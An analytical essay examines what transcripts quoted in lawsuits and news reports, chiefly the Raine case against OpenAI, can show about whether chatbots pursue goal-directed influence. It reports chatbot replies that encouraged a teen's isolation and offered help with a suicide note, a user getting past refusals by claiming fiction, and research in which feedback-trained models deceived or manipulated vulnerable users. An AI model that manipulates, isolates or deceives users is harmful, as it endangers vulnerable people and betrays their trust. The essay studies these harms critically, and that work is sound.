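# What chatbot transcripts from lawsuits and news reports can and cannot show about goal-directed influence

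## The published transcripts and what an audit of them would have to show

Since 2024, bereaved families, lawyers, reporters and some users have published parts of conversations that people had with chatbots such as ChatGPT and Character.AI before a suicide, a killing or a long delusion. In many of these texts the chatbot flatters the user, claims a special bond or encourages a dangerous plan. Readers disagree about why. An audit, which checks the records against a question fixed in advance, would have to find out whether the chatbot was pursuing an aim of its own or doing something simpler that produces much the same text.

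Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of talking to ChatGPT. His parents sued its developer, OpenAI, that August, and their lawyers placed one exchange near the front of the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*. Adam had told ChatGPT that he was close only to it and to his brother. ChatGPT replied that his brother might love him, but "he's only met the version of you you let him see". It claimed that it had seen everything, including his darkest thoughts, and ended with "I'm still here. Still listening. Still your friend."

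The lawyers explain the quoted reply by saying that ChatGPT was working to displace Adam's family "in the pursuit of deeper engagement", a phrase they kept in the *First Amended Complaint*. In that passage they paraphrase Adam's message. ABC7 Chicago's *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide* reduces the message further, to a conversation about his brother. The reply on its own fits at least three explanations.

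Sycophancy is a trained tendency to agree with, praise and validate the user. On this reading, Adam described himself as a boy with very few confidants, and ChatGPT repeated the description in warmer words. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) lists a chatbot's claim to understand the user better than other people do as one of six marks of sycophancy, so the Raine reply would almost by definition count as sycophantic. But that label classifies messages without explaining what produced them. If sycophancy is the explanation, the reply should follow the user's stance. A sycophantic model would have praised Adam's brother if Adam had written that nobody knew him as well as his brother did, and it would have apologised and dropped the remark if Adam had objected to it.

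Role-play completion means continuing the character or story that the conversation has set up, with no aim beyond it. The boy had confided in ChatGPT for months, which gave it the role of the friend who knows everything, and fiction has many such friends who talk this way. If this explains the reply, the boy should get a different answer in a new conversation where nobody had set up the character, and a stranger who set up the same character should get much the same answer.

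Goal-directed influence is steering a person towards an end that the system itself pursues, and changing methods when the person resists. The end might be longer conversations, or a user who depends on the chatbot. If ChatGPT was influencing Adam in this way, it would have criticized his brother when the brother competed for Adam's attention, and left him alone otherwise. If Adam defended him, ChatGPT would have returned to the subject in another way, perhaps by appealing to guilt or worry. It would also have behaved the same way with people who had never treated it as a confidant.

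These definitions don't require consciousness or malice. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) use "intent" in the same minimal sense in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. They say a system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective, and they expressly make no claim about minds or moral status.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

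A chatbot produces its replies with a language model, which takes in a text and returns a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Software draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. Because the draw is random, the same text can lead to different replies. A published reply is therefore one sample of the replies the model might have given, and nobody can tell from that sample alone whether it was typical.

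A model's context is everything it receives before it writes, including the user's messages and the earlier replies. In most products the context begins with a system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer that users usually cannot see. A product may also insert memory, meaning notes or passages from the user's earlier conversations. Some models write out reasoning before they answer, which the user sees only in summary or not at all.

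In ordinary use, a chatbot's weights stay fixed while people chat, so nothing passes from one conversation to the next unless the product copies text between them. If a chatbot tried to influence someone toward the same goal for months, that goal would have to be in the weights or in the copied text. A goal in the weights should show up with other users too, and an auditor could read any text the product carried forward.

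A model snapshot is one exact version of the weights. A product name such as GPT-4o covers several snapshots, so two people who used "GPT-4o" some months apart may have talked to different models. A full log is every message that a user and a chatbot exchanged across all conversations and accounts, in order and with times. Even a full log may lack the system prompt and the memory, which are part of the context. An auditor who had both the snapshot and the context could do a replay, which means giving the model the recorded conversation up to some point and sampling its next reply as many times as needed.

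### The cases

The chats in the main cases became public in different ways. Two teenagers' conversations came out through their parents' lawsuits. Sewell Setzer III died in February 2024, aged 14, after long conversations with characters on Character.AI, and his mother quoted them in the complaint she filed in Florida that October. The Raine suit followed in August 2025 and was the first of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI replied in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint used "selective portions" of the chats.

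Stein-Erik Soelberg posted recordings of his conversations with ChatGPT on social media before he killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in August 2025. Her estate sued in December over GPT-4o's behavior and alleges that OpenAI is withholding the full logs, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case*.

Two other ChatGPT users survived and gave their conversations to *The New York Times*. In June 2025, the newspaper wrote about Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant whom ChatGPT had encouraged to believe that he lived in a simulation. In August, it wrote about Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who had spent three weeks in May convinced that he and ChatGPT had made a mathematical discovery.

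On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that the magazine *Mother Jones* published parts of her conversations with ChatGPT, and that a federal judge in California ordered the logs released, with narrow redactions, on 3 December.

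### Five criteria for goal-directed influence

Researchers have no agreed test for whether a system has a goal, as Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. But one can build a test for the chatbot cases from parts of the existing literature.

Carroll and colleagues group the ideas behind "manipulation" under incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Harm doesn't help identify goal-directed influence, because a reply can do terrible harm with no aim behind it. Incentives show where an aim might come from, because training rewards some behaviour and influencing people may be a way to earn the reward. But as Carroll and colleagues point out, a system can have an incentive and never act on it. That leaves intent and covertness, and most of the criteria below describe what they would look like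 in a conversation.

If a chatbot has a goal of its own, that goal should recur across unrelated conversations. Recurrence alone proves little, since a flattering model flatters everyone. An audit would have to find the same specific goal, such as drawing users away from their relatives, even with users who gave no opening for it. It would also have to check that the conversations are unrelated. Moore and colleagues describe a participant who asked the chatbot for a ritual text that would preserve its personality, then pasted that text into conversation after conversation. A reader who missed the pasted text might attribute the recurring personality to the model itself.

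A second criterion is that the chatbot changes its methods when the user resists but keeps the same goal. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a system looks like one that plans if it adapts to keep or increase its influence over a person. This criterion most clearly distinguishes goal-directed influence from sycophancy, because a sycophantic model gives way when the user resists. Role-play is harder to rule out. Language models train on novels that contain manipulators, and Carroll and colleagues name this as the simplest way for a model to pick up manipulation. A model playing a possessive lover may argue, sulk and plead in turn only because such a character would.

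The behaviour should also depend on whether it serves the end. An auditor can test this by changing only one fact, such as making the brother live abroad and never call, so that belittling him gains nothing. An experiment by Arghal and colleagues shows why this test is needed. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, navigate a grid to a goal square. In one version the grid contained a key but no door for it to open. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves went towards it. An observer who saw only those moves might conclude that the model was pursuing keys. More likely, it had learned to associate keys with this kind of puzzle because they matter in most of them. Similarly, a chatbot could produce an intimate line because the conversation was intimate, whether or not the line achieved anything.

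Concealment of the aim is the weakest of the five. Carroll and colleagues distinguish manipulation from open persuasion by its covertness, and they note that covertness doesn't require false statements. For example, someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can recite true stories of recent crashes. But most users know so little about how chatbots work that nearly everything a chatbot does is covert in some sense. Manipulation can also happen in the open. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin and colleagues, 2023) gives the guilt trip as a form of manipulation for which covertness is a poor guide. Concealment should count as evidence of goal-directed influence when the purpose stated in the hidden reasoning differs from the one stated in the visible reply, but a lack of concealment should count for little.

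Finally, an audit would have to show that the goal did not come from the user, the developer's instructions or a story. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much instructions that users cannot see can change a model's replies. It reports nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, most of whom discussed a policy, an investment or a food supplement with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The system prompt gave the model a covert goal, such as winning the participant over to one side. In the policy conversations, when the prompt also told the model to use eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one of them. When the prompt gave only the goal and an instruction not to deceive, 8.8% did. A participant's transcript would include the appeals to fear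 but not the prompt. In both conditions, the model steered people towards a goal that the researchers had given it.

This last criterion concerns only the context. All of a model's tendencies come from either its context or its training, so an end that training instilled still counts as the system's own, whether or not the developer intended it.

Training also makes sycophancy harder to distinguish from goal-directed influence. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn approval from simulated users. In therapy-like conversations, some of these users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from cues in their background and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else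 sensible advice. In another setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that failed. After training, it sometimes lied that the booking had gone through, and sometimes tried to talk the user out of the trip.

Approval was the reward in each case, but the model's way of getting it varied with the person and the situation. An auditor who had only a vulnerable user's log would see extreme sycophancy, and would need other users' logs to see that the behaviour was selective. The experiment is limited because the users were simulated and Williams and colleagues chose settings in which they expected trouble. It still shows that a model can start at the wish-to-please end of the scale and end up behaving in a way that meets the criterion of depending on what the model gains.

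In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because there is no natural level of detail at which to describe a goal. A tennis player who wins may have wanted to win, or to win by a certain margin, and the match may look the same either way. The Raine reply would equally serve the goals of keeping Adam talking, keeping him away from his brother, or earning his approval for the next message. In their view, attributing a goal to a system only describes how well some formal model fits it.

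Auditors can accept most of this. They have to name a goal before anyone opens the logs, then test whether that goal predicts the chatbot's replies better than sycophancy or role-play does. The result will apply only to the named goal and will not settle whether the chatbot had some other one. Many readers of the transcripts want a broader result, but the right data could support this one.

| Criterion | Data needed to test it | What it helps to exclude |
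|---|---|---|
| 1. The same end recurs across unrelated conversations | Full logs from many users of the same snapshot, including users who came to no harm; memory and pasted text, to confirm that the conversations are unrelated | Role-play completion |
| 2. Means change when the user resists, while the end stays | The unbroken log before and after each objection; replays with firmer, milder and no objections | Sycophancy |
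| 3. The behaviour depends on whether it serves the end | The snapshot and the complete context, for replays that change one fact at a time; comparable logs from other users | Stock phrases and habits |
| 4. The aim is concealed | Hidden reasoning, where it exists, beside the text the user saw; the system prompt | Open persuasion |
| 5. The end came from neither the user, the developer's instructions nor a story | System prompt, memory, custom settings, uploaded files and the conversation from its first message | Role-play completion and obedience to instructions |

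A published excerpt contains almost none of what the middle column lists. Records of behaviour may not be enough either. Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity, and used them to recover a rough map of the grid and some of the planned moves. They conclude that it is necessary to examine a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. Doing so in the chatbot cases would require access to the models' weights.

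### Weighing a piece of evidence

Each criterion compares explanations, so the natural measure of evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under another. A ratio of 1 means the evidence favours neither. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) uses such a ratio to measure goal-directedness. It divides the probability of drawing a system's pattern of behaviour from a more goal-directed set of patterns by the probability of drawing it from a less goal-directed set.

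*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) takes a related approach, in which a system is goal-directed to the extent that supposing it has a goal helps predict what it does. In the paper's example, a mouse goes towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. A forecast's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the mouse's actual move. The best goal-based forecast averages −0.50, and a coin toss averages −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would reach 0.69.

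The method is harder to apply to chatbots, for reasons MacDermott and colleagues partly foresee. They note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little, because any fixed way of writing counts as perfectly aimed at its own output. The goal has to be something outside the text, such as whether the user stays or calls his brother. They also cannot compute their measure from observation alone. They need to test other behaviours in the same environment, and in the chatbot cases part of that environment was a person. Simulated users are an imperfect substitute, since Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative cues in simulated conversations than in real ones. The mouse was compared with random behaviour, but a sycophantic chatbot is far from random, so the relevant comparison is with sycophancy and role-play.

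Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot trying to isolate its users would respond to a mention of a close brother with a remark like the one in the Raine complaint 30 times in 100, and that a merely sycophantic chatbot would do so 20 times in 100. The likelihood ratio is 30/20, or 1.5. If an auditor initially gave the isolating aim a 10% chance and sycophancy 90%, multiplying the odds of 1 to 9 by 1.5 gives 1 to 6. The remark is chilling, but it raises the auditor's estimate only from 10% to about 14%.

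Suppose the full log continued, with the user defending his brother and the chatbot attacking the brother again in a different way. Suppose also that, given the earlier remark, this happens 40 times in 100 if the aim is there and 4 times in 100 if the chatbot is only sycophantic. Persistence is then 10 times as likely with the aim, and seeing it raises the chance that the aim is there from 14% to about 63%. If the chatbot instead backed down, which on the same figures happens 60 times in 100 with the aim and 96 times without it, the chance falls to about 9%. The message after the quotation can therefore be stronger evidence than the quotation. However, the same persistence might not help distinguish the aim from role-play, because a chatbot cast as a jealous friend would also persist. To tell role-play from an aim of the chatbot's own, the auditor would have to find out who had cast it in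 that role.

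## How complaints and court answers choose their quotations

A complaint opens a civil lawsuit by alleging facts that would, if true, entitle the plaintiffs to damages or a court order. If the defendant asks the judge to dismiss the case at that stage, the judge generally takes the alleged facts as true and decides only whether they amount to a legal claim. The plaintiffs' lawyers therefore search the conversations for lines that support their claims. The Raines' lawyers made seven claims, including design defect, failure to warn and wrongful death, which gave them reason to quote a reply that belittles a boy's brother rather than one about geometry.

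In an answer, the defendant admits or denies the allegations and sets out its defences. OpenAI filed its answer to the Raines' lawsuit on 25 November 2025. Tangermann's *OpenAI Says Boy's Death Was His Own Fault for Using ChatGPT Wrong* reported that one of its defences was that Adam had misused the product. That defence gave OpenAI's lawyers reason to search the same log for different lines, such as Adam's accounts of earlier suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT's advice to seek help, and the ways Adam got around the safeguards.

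Neither side sampled the chat logs. Sampling would require setting a rule in advance, such as taking every hundredth message, and then publishing all the selected messages, including those about homework.

### Two counts of one log

The Raines' lawyers included some counts in their *Complaint* (2025). They reported that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, about six times as often. They also reported that OpenAI's automatic moderation system, which estimates how likely a message is to contain self-harm content, flagged 377 messages. It scored 181 of them above 50% and 23 above 90%. The *First Amended Complaint* repeats these figures.

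OpenAI's lawyers instead counted referrals. According to Insurance Journal, they wrote that ChatGPT had directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times", and that a full reading of the chats showed that ChatGPT had not caused his death. Storyboard18 reported that the referrals were spread over about nine months of use.

Both counts can be true, and some messages may well belong to both. The main American helpline is called the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, so ChatGPT mentioned suicide every time it named the helpline. The Raines' lawyers acknowledge that there were referrals, writing that ChatGPT sometimes added "perfunctory crisis resources" and met Adam's most explicit statements with "gentle suggestions to reach out for help". Adam's father saw helpline messages "again and again" when he read the chats, according to a *New York Times* report copied in the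 AI Incident Database. But in their account of the conversations, the lawyers quote none of the messages that gave crisis resources.

*The Washington Post* made a third count using account data shared by the family's lawyers. According to the Free Press Journal, it found that ChatGPT warned against suicide 74 times and mentioned "hanging" 243 times. Storyboard18 describes the 74 warnings as hotline alerts between December and April. The Post's count of warnings need not conflict with OpenAI's figure, which covers a longer period and includes advice to talk to a trusted person.

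These counts are totals, not rates. The 100 referrals come to nearly one for every two of Adam's 213 mentions of suicide, but only about one for every four of the 377 flagged messages. An auditor would need to know how many of Adam's messages called for a referral and how many of those got one, and neither side's count shows this. ChatGPT's mentions of suicide outnumber Adam's six to one, but it often answered a single line from him with several paragraphs. If it wrote six times as many words as he did, the two mentioned suicide at the same rate per word.

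The *First Amended Complaint* comes closest to giving a total. It puts Adam's use at a few dozen chats a day in January and more than 300 a day by April, and his time on ChatGPT at 3.7 hours a day by March. Three hundred chats in 3.7 hours would be one every 44 seconds, so "chats" probably means messages, not whole conversations. If the number rose from 36 a day on 1 January to 300 on 11 April, the total for that period would be between 12,500 and 17,000, depending on the shape of the rise. One hundred referrals would then be fewer than one in every hundred messages.

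The lawyers call the pattern of escalation "unmistakable" because flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. They also report a tenfold increase in messages with self-harm language. But by their own figures in the same passage, Adam's total use grew about as fast, so the share of such messages may hardly have changed. The figures are too imprecise to be sure, since a steady rise to just over 20 flags a week would give roughly 220 between December and April, well short of the 377 reported. Some weeks probably had many more than 20. Twenty such messages a week from a 16-year-old is an emergency whatever their share of the log, but an auditor needs the share to tell whether ChatGPT's behaviour changed.

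The family's lawyers answered OpenAI by pointing to particular ChatGPT replies. Tangermann reported that Jay Edelson, their lead counsel, called the filing "disturbing" and said that OpenAI had "no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life". His colleague J. Eli Wade-Scott told PolitiFact that it was disingenuous of OpenAI to shift liability, and cited the message in which ChatGPT told Adam that he didn't owe his parents his survival and offered to help with a suicide note. In these statements, neither lawyer disputed the number of referrals. Focusing on particular replies is reasonable in an argument about blame, since one terrible reply at the wrong moment may matter more than a hundred good ones, but it is less useful for working out what ChatGPT was doing across thousands of messages.

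The context OpenAI supplied has a different weakness. OpenAI said the complaint's excerpts "require more context" and that its court answer provided it, including "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances". Its lawyers cited Adam's statements that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT and that people had ignored his cries for help. Those facts bear on why Adam died, but they explain little about why ChatGPT wrote what it did, beyond showing what text it had received.

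The context OpenAI supplied also consisted of excerpts. TechCrunch's *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* notes that the answer quotes parts of the chats, while the transcripts were submitted to the court under seal. At first, most people could not read the answer either, so they saw only what journalists selected from the excerpts OpenAI's lawyers had chosen. Gizmodo pointed out that Bloomberg had reported on the answer without linking to it and that it was not yet on the court's website.

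### Why striking quotations discriminate poorly

If a log contains N messages from the chatbot and a proportion p of them are striking enough to quote, the lawyers have about N × p lines to choose from. To judge what the quotations show, a reader needs to know whether the lawyers would also have found enough quotable lines if the chatbot had been merely sycophantic.

Suppose a log contains 20,000 chatbot messages, the same order of magnitude as the rough estimate for Adam's. If a sycophantic chatbot writes a striking line once in 500 messages, the log will contain about 40. If the messages are independent, the chance that lawyers can find at least 20 is about 99.98%. If a chatbot trying to isolate its users writes such lines five times as often, its log will contain about 200, and the lawyers are practically certain to find 20. The likelihood ratio in favour of the isolating aim, given a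 complaint that quotes 20 striking lines, is therefore 1 divided by 0.9998, or 1.0002. An auditor who gave that aim a 10% chance before reading the complaint should still give it about 10% afterwards.

The result depends heavily on the length of the log. In a log of 5,000 messages, the sycophantic chatbot would write about 10 striking lines and the isolating one about 50. The chance of finding at least 20 would be about 0.35% in the first case and almost 100% in the second, a ratio of around 290. So the same 20 quotations could be worthless or very strong evidence, and a reader who knows neither the length of the log (N) nor the rate of striking lines (p) cannot tell which. A reader can't estimate p from a complaint, though researchers who measure such rates in full logs can help.

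Real messages are not independent, because one intimate reply makes the next more likely. Suppose the striking lines come in bursts of ten, and the sycophantic log has four bursts on average. The chance that it has at least two bursts, and so at least 20 striking lines, is then about 91%, and the likelihood ratio rises only to 1.1. The ratio is similarly low for a single dreadful line. If a sycophantic chatbot writes one such line per 10,000 messages, there is an 86% chance that a log of 20,000 messages contains at least one. At five times the rate, the chance is nearly 100%, which gives a ratio of about 1.2.

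Some lines may be too specific for sycophancy to produce, and one such quotation would be stronger evidence of goal-directed influence than 20 intimate ones. An example would be a message in which the chatbot, in a new conversation about algebra, returned unprompted to the faults of the user's brother. (A chatbot's confession to a secret plan looks like such a line, but users can often get confessions by asking for them.) The algebra message, though, is significant only because of its context. A reader would have to see that the conversation was new, that nobody had mentioned the brother, and that memory had not carried the subject over.

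OpenAI's 100 referrals are weak evidence for the same reason. According to the *New York Times* report, OpenAI trained ChatGPT to encourage people to contact a helpline when it detects signs of distress or self-harm. A chatbot with that training would probably produce many referrals whether it was sycophantic, playing a role or trying to isolate the user. An auditor would learn more from what ChatGPT wrote after each referral. The Raines' lawyers say it kept engaging with Adam's questions, but a chatbot that simply answers each message would do that too.

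### What a cut removes

The Raines' lawyers quote several exchanges twice, briefly at the start of the complaint and at greater length later. Comparing the two versions shows how much can change even when every quoted word is genuine.

On 24 March 2025, after Adam's mother failed to notice an injury, ChatGPT told him, "You're not invisible to me." On 27 March, he described a difficult talk with her, and ChatGPT told him that it was "okay—and honestly wise—to avoid opening up to your mom" about his pain. A few minutes later, he wrote that he wanted to leave his noose where someone would find it and stop him, and ChatGPT asked him not to leave it out. The lawyers argue that these replies show a systematic effort to isolate him. The replies are among the complaint's best evidence of an aim, because they all tend to isolate him but do so in different ways.

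However, the lawyers paraphrase rather than quote what Adam wrote just before the advice about his mother. The words "it's okay" suggest that he had said he would rather keep quiet, or had asked whether he could. If so, ChatGPT was agreeing with him, but if he had written that he meant to try again with her, it was steering him away. Without his message, readers can't tell whether he was resisting, so they can't apply the second criterion, that the means change when the user resists. The fifth criterion fails as well, since the idea of staying silent may have come from Adam.

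ChatGPT's request about the noose is harder to explain as sycophancy, because it went against what Adam had said he wanted. But the lawyers replaced some of the reply with dots. The missing words may have given a reason for the request, and a worried friend might also ask someone to put a noose away. The short version in the opening pages leaves out more, including ChatGPT's offer to "think through who might be safest" if Adam wants to talk to someone in real life, and the sentence that follows it, "Or we can keep it just here, just us." The offer weakens the case that ChatGPT aimed to isolate Adam, but the next sentence strengthens it.

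Selective quotation can also remove refusals and story frames. In another exchange that March, Adam asked a practical question about a method of suicide. The lawyers replaced ChatGPT's first reply with a bracketed note that it initially resisted and provided crisis resources. Adam then wrote that he was building a character, and ChatGPT answered the question for the character. A quotation that started with the answer would have left out the only sign of role-play completion. One that started with Adam's remark would have made the story look like his idea, because it would have left out ChatGPT's earlier offer to help if he was asking "from a writing or world-building angle". OpenAI argues that Adam got around its safeguards, and the family's lawyers argue that ChatGPT taught him how. Under the fifth criterion, the source of the goal, the same exchange can point to Adam or to ChatGPT depending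 on where the quotation starts.

Replacing a refusal with a note also makes it harder to test the third criterion, that the behaviour depends on whether it serves the end. An auditor would test this by comparing the requests that ChatGPT refused with those it granted to find what made the difference. The note does show that ChatGPT gave up its refusal after one sentence from Adam. Similarly, when he made light of an injury on 4 April, it "backed down", as the lawyers put it, and talked about his depression without insisting on emergency help. Giving way is typical of sycophancy. But both times ChatGPT gave up an attempt to protect him, and a chatbot with the goal of keeping him to itself might have done so just as readily.

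The order of messages can also change. In the opening summary of Adam's last conversation, he asks whether what he has built could hold a person, and ChatGPT says that it could, then offers to help him improve it. In the fuller version, the offer comes one message earlier, in reply to a vaguer question about whether his work was good. Unless ChatGPT made the offer twice, the summary has the order wrong. The summary also omits a condition from ChatGPT's answer, putting a full stop where the fuller version has a comma. An offer made after Adam's question about a person is a response to a stated purpose, while an earlier one might be a stock reply about knots, although ChatGPT had months of reasons to suspect more. The second and third criteria depend on the true order because they concern what the chatbot did after something else had happened.

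The lawyers' dates for one message also conflict. In the opening pages they place ChatGPT's offer to help with a suicide note five days before Adam's death. Later in the same document they date it to the early morning of 10 April, the day before he died. In the statement Tangermann quotes, Edelson puts it in the last hours of Adam's life. This is probably carelessness, but accurate times help an auditor tell whether two replies came from the same conversation, which the first criterion requires, and identify the model snapshot needed for a replay. Cutting the conversation makes little difference to the fourth criterion, concealment, because even the full version would contain only what Adam could see.

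### The rules of completeness

Courts have long known that a party can mislead with a true quotation. In American federal courts the remedy is Rule 106 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which lawyers call the rule of completeness. If one party introduces all or part of a statement, the other may require the introduction of any other part, or any other statement, "that in fairness ought to be considered ...", in the wording of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*. The other party doesn't have to wait for its own turn to present evidence.

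The current wording took effect on 1 December 2023. The older text, which John Marshall Law School (2023) prints beside the new one, covered only writings and recorded statements. The new text also covers unrecorded speech, and it lets a party introduce the part that completes a quotation "over a hearsay objection". Hearsay is, roughly, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true, and courts often exclude it. Before the change, a party in some courts could quote part of a conversation and then use the hearsay rule to keep out the rest.

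The amendment did not give parties a right to the whole document. Whether completion is necessary still depends on what the committee's note calls the "existing fairness standard" (Carolina Academic Press, *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, 2023). Under that standard, which the committee described in its May 2021 report (reprinted by the Colorado Judicial Branch, 2025), the first party must have used the statement in a misleading way, and the added part must correct the false impression.

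*Raine* is in a California state court, where section 356 of the state's Evidence Code applies instead and is somewhat broader. When one party puts part of a conversation in evidence, the other may inquire into everything in it on the same subject, and may also introduce a separate conversation if the first can't be understood without it. OpenAI could therefore ask for Adam's message before the advice about his mother, and the family could ask for ChatGPT's messages after each referral.

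Both rules govern evidence, and a complaint is not evidence, so lawyers can quote selectively in a complaint or an answer without triggering either rule. The rules normally apply at a trial or hearing, and few cases have got that far. In late December 2025, none of the wrongful-death suits against OpenAI over ChatGPT had reached trial, according to a *Washington Post* article quoted in *74 suicide warnings and 243 mentions of hanging* (Currier, 2025).

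Even at trial, the rules apply only if the opposing party invokes them, and it will ask for the parts that help its case. Neither side has a reason to request a passage that would embarrass both. A judge can also seal admitted evidence, so a jury may read pages that the public never sees. The test of relevance is also too narrow for an audit. Adam's questions about geometry and Spanish verbs don't correct a false impression about suicide and aren't on the same subject, so neither rule gives a party grounds to add them. An auditor would still want them, to check whether ChatGPT brought up his family when the questions gave it no opening to do so.

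## How cases reach reporters, lawyers and researchers

Someone has to find a chat log and bring it to a lawyer or reporter before they can choose lines from it. Most harmful conversations probably never reach one. Those that do differ from the rest in ways that can make a chatbot seem to have an aim.

### From a conversation to a known case

Before a case can reach a reporter, lawyer or researcher, someone has to find the conversations. The *New York Times* reporter Kashmir Hill recounted in The Verge's *How chatbots — and their makers — are enabling AI psychosis* (2025) that after Adam Raine's death, his father searched Adam's phone, expecting to find an explanation in the text messages or social media apps, and found the conversations when he opened ChatGPT. A family that can't unlock the phone, or doesn't think of opening the chatbot, won't find the conversations and so can't report them.

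The logs that families find are probably longer than most. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, describe a month-long study in which OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily. The people who used it most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. Whether or not heavy use caused the harm, it produces long logs, and striking quotations from long logs are the weakest evidence.

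Someone then has to recognise that the chatbot played a part, and people learn what to recognise from published cases. James, a man in upstate New York, had spent $900 on a computer system to free ChatGPT from OpenAI. He was still trying to rescue it when he read the *Times* article about Allan Brooks. He says in KIOS's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) that within a few paragraphs he was thinking "this is what happened to me". Someone whose chatbot had misled them in a very different way would not have recognised their own experience in that article. Later cases therefore resemble earlier ones partly because coverage of the earlier ones brought them to light.

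Online Journalism Awards' *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions* describes how *The Wall Street Journal* found its cases through a similar chain. Columnist Julie Jargon interviewed people who had suffered delusions and profiled one of them, Jacob Irwin, in July 2025. A resident of Greenwich, Connecticut, then told her about Stein-Erik Soelberg. Her coverage of Soelberg led to another tip, about Jonathan Gavalas, who fell in love with a persona on Google's Gemini and later killed himself.

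Two of Jargon's colleagues instead collected publicly indexed ChatGPT logs from the internet. This doesn't rely on people contacting a newspaper, but it still misses everyone who kept their conversations private. The *Journal* argues that the similarities among these logs point to "a potential risk in the bot's basic programming". That may be right, but how well the similarities support it depends on how the reporters searched. Futurism describes a software developer who had seen a woman's delusions and searched the web for words that seemed to go with them. He found hundreds of pages, which shared a vocabulary because he had searched for it.

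Many people also come forward through the Human Line Project, a support group founded by Etienne Brisson. Early members arrived through Reddit and an online form. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* reports that the group later had about 400 members and began vetting newcomers after defenders of AI trolled its early meetings. People who remember similar conversations fondly, or who still believe what the chatbot told them, are unlikely to join.

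The project also connects people with lawyers, according to The National's *AI users are reporting spirals into paranoia, delusion and psychosis* (2025). Lawyers need an injury that a court can compensate, a defendant who can pay, and evidence linking the two, so they tend to take the most serious cases. According to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi, a *Times* investigation found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. The Social Media Victims Law Center, an American law firm, brought seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025. Four concern suicides and three concern life-threatening delusions, according to *ChatGPT told them they were special*. Deaths make up about 6% of the newspaper's cases and 57% of the law firm's.

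Reporters and researchers favour people who can tell their story. Brooks is a recruiter, Eugene Torres is an accountant, and Micky Small, who appears in several reports, is a screenwriter. Moore and colleagues left out logs that were not in English, were hard to parse, or showed no signs of delusion.

Their recruitment also favoured ChatGPT users, since they advertised the study partly through a Bloomberg feature about delusions and ChatGPT. Of the chats they collected, 81% were with GPT-4o. Hill likewise calls GPT-4o the link between all her stories. Researchers and reporters gathered these cases largely by asking about ChatGPT, so the cases can't show whether GPT-4o was worse than other models, though it may well have been.

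Cases also reach reporters through clinicians, a partly separate route. More than 100 therapists and psychiatrists told the *Times* about patients' experiences with chatbots, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026). Their patients didn't have to contact a journalist or join a group, but they had to seek treatment or become ill enough for someone else to seek it for them.

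Small preferences at each step compound. Suppose 1% of harmful conversations have some trait, such as a chatbot that tells the user he has a mission, and that these conversations are three times as likely as others to get through each of four steps: someone finds the log, recognises the chatbot's part, contacts a reporter or lawyer, and persuades that person to take the case. The odds of the trait would then rise from 1:99 to 81:99, so 45% of known cases would have it.

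### One person in several reports

In February 2026, Micky Small told her story in OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her*. She appeared again in May in CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, which drew on interviews with five people from support groups and cited a study by Moore and colleagues. Moore and colleagues also obtained logs through the Human Line Project, so the interviews and the study may not be independent evidence.

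Moore and colleagues recruited other participants through an online survey, public announcements, word of mouth and referrals from journalists. Some participants had already appeared in what the researchers call "prominent reporting". Brooks connects several of these routes. He told his story to the *Times* and became the Human Line Project's first employee that October. Moore and colleagues thank him, among others, for connecting them with participants.

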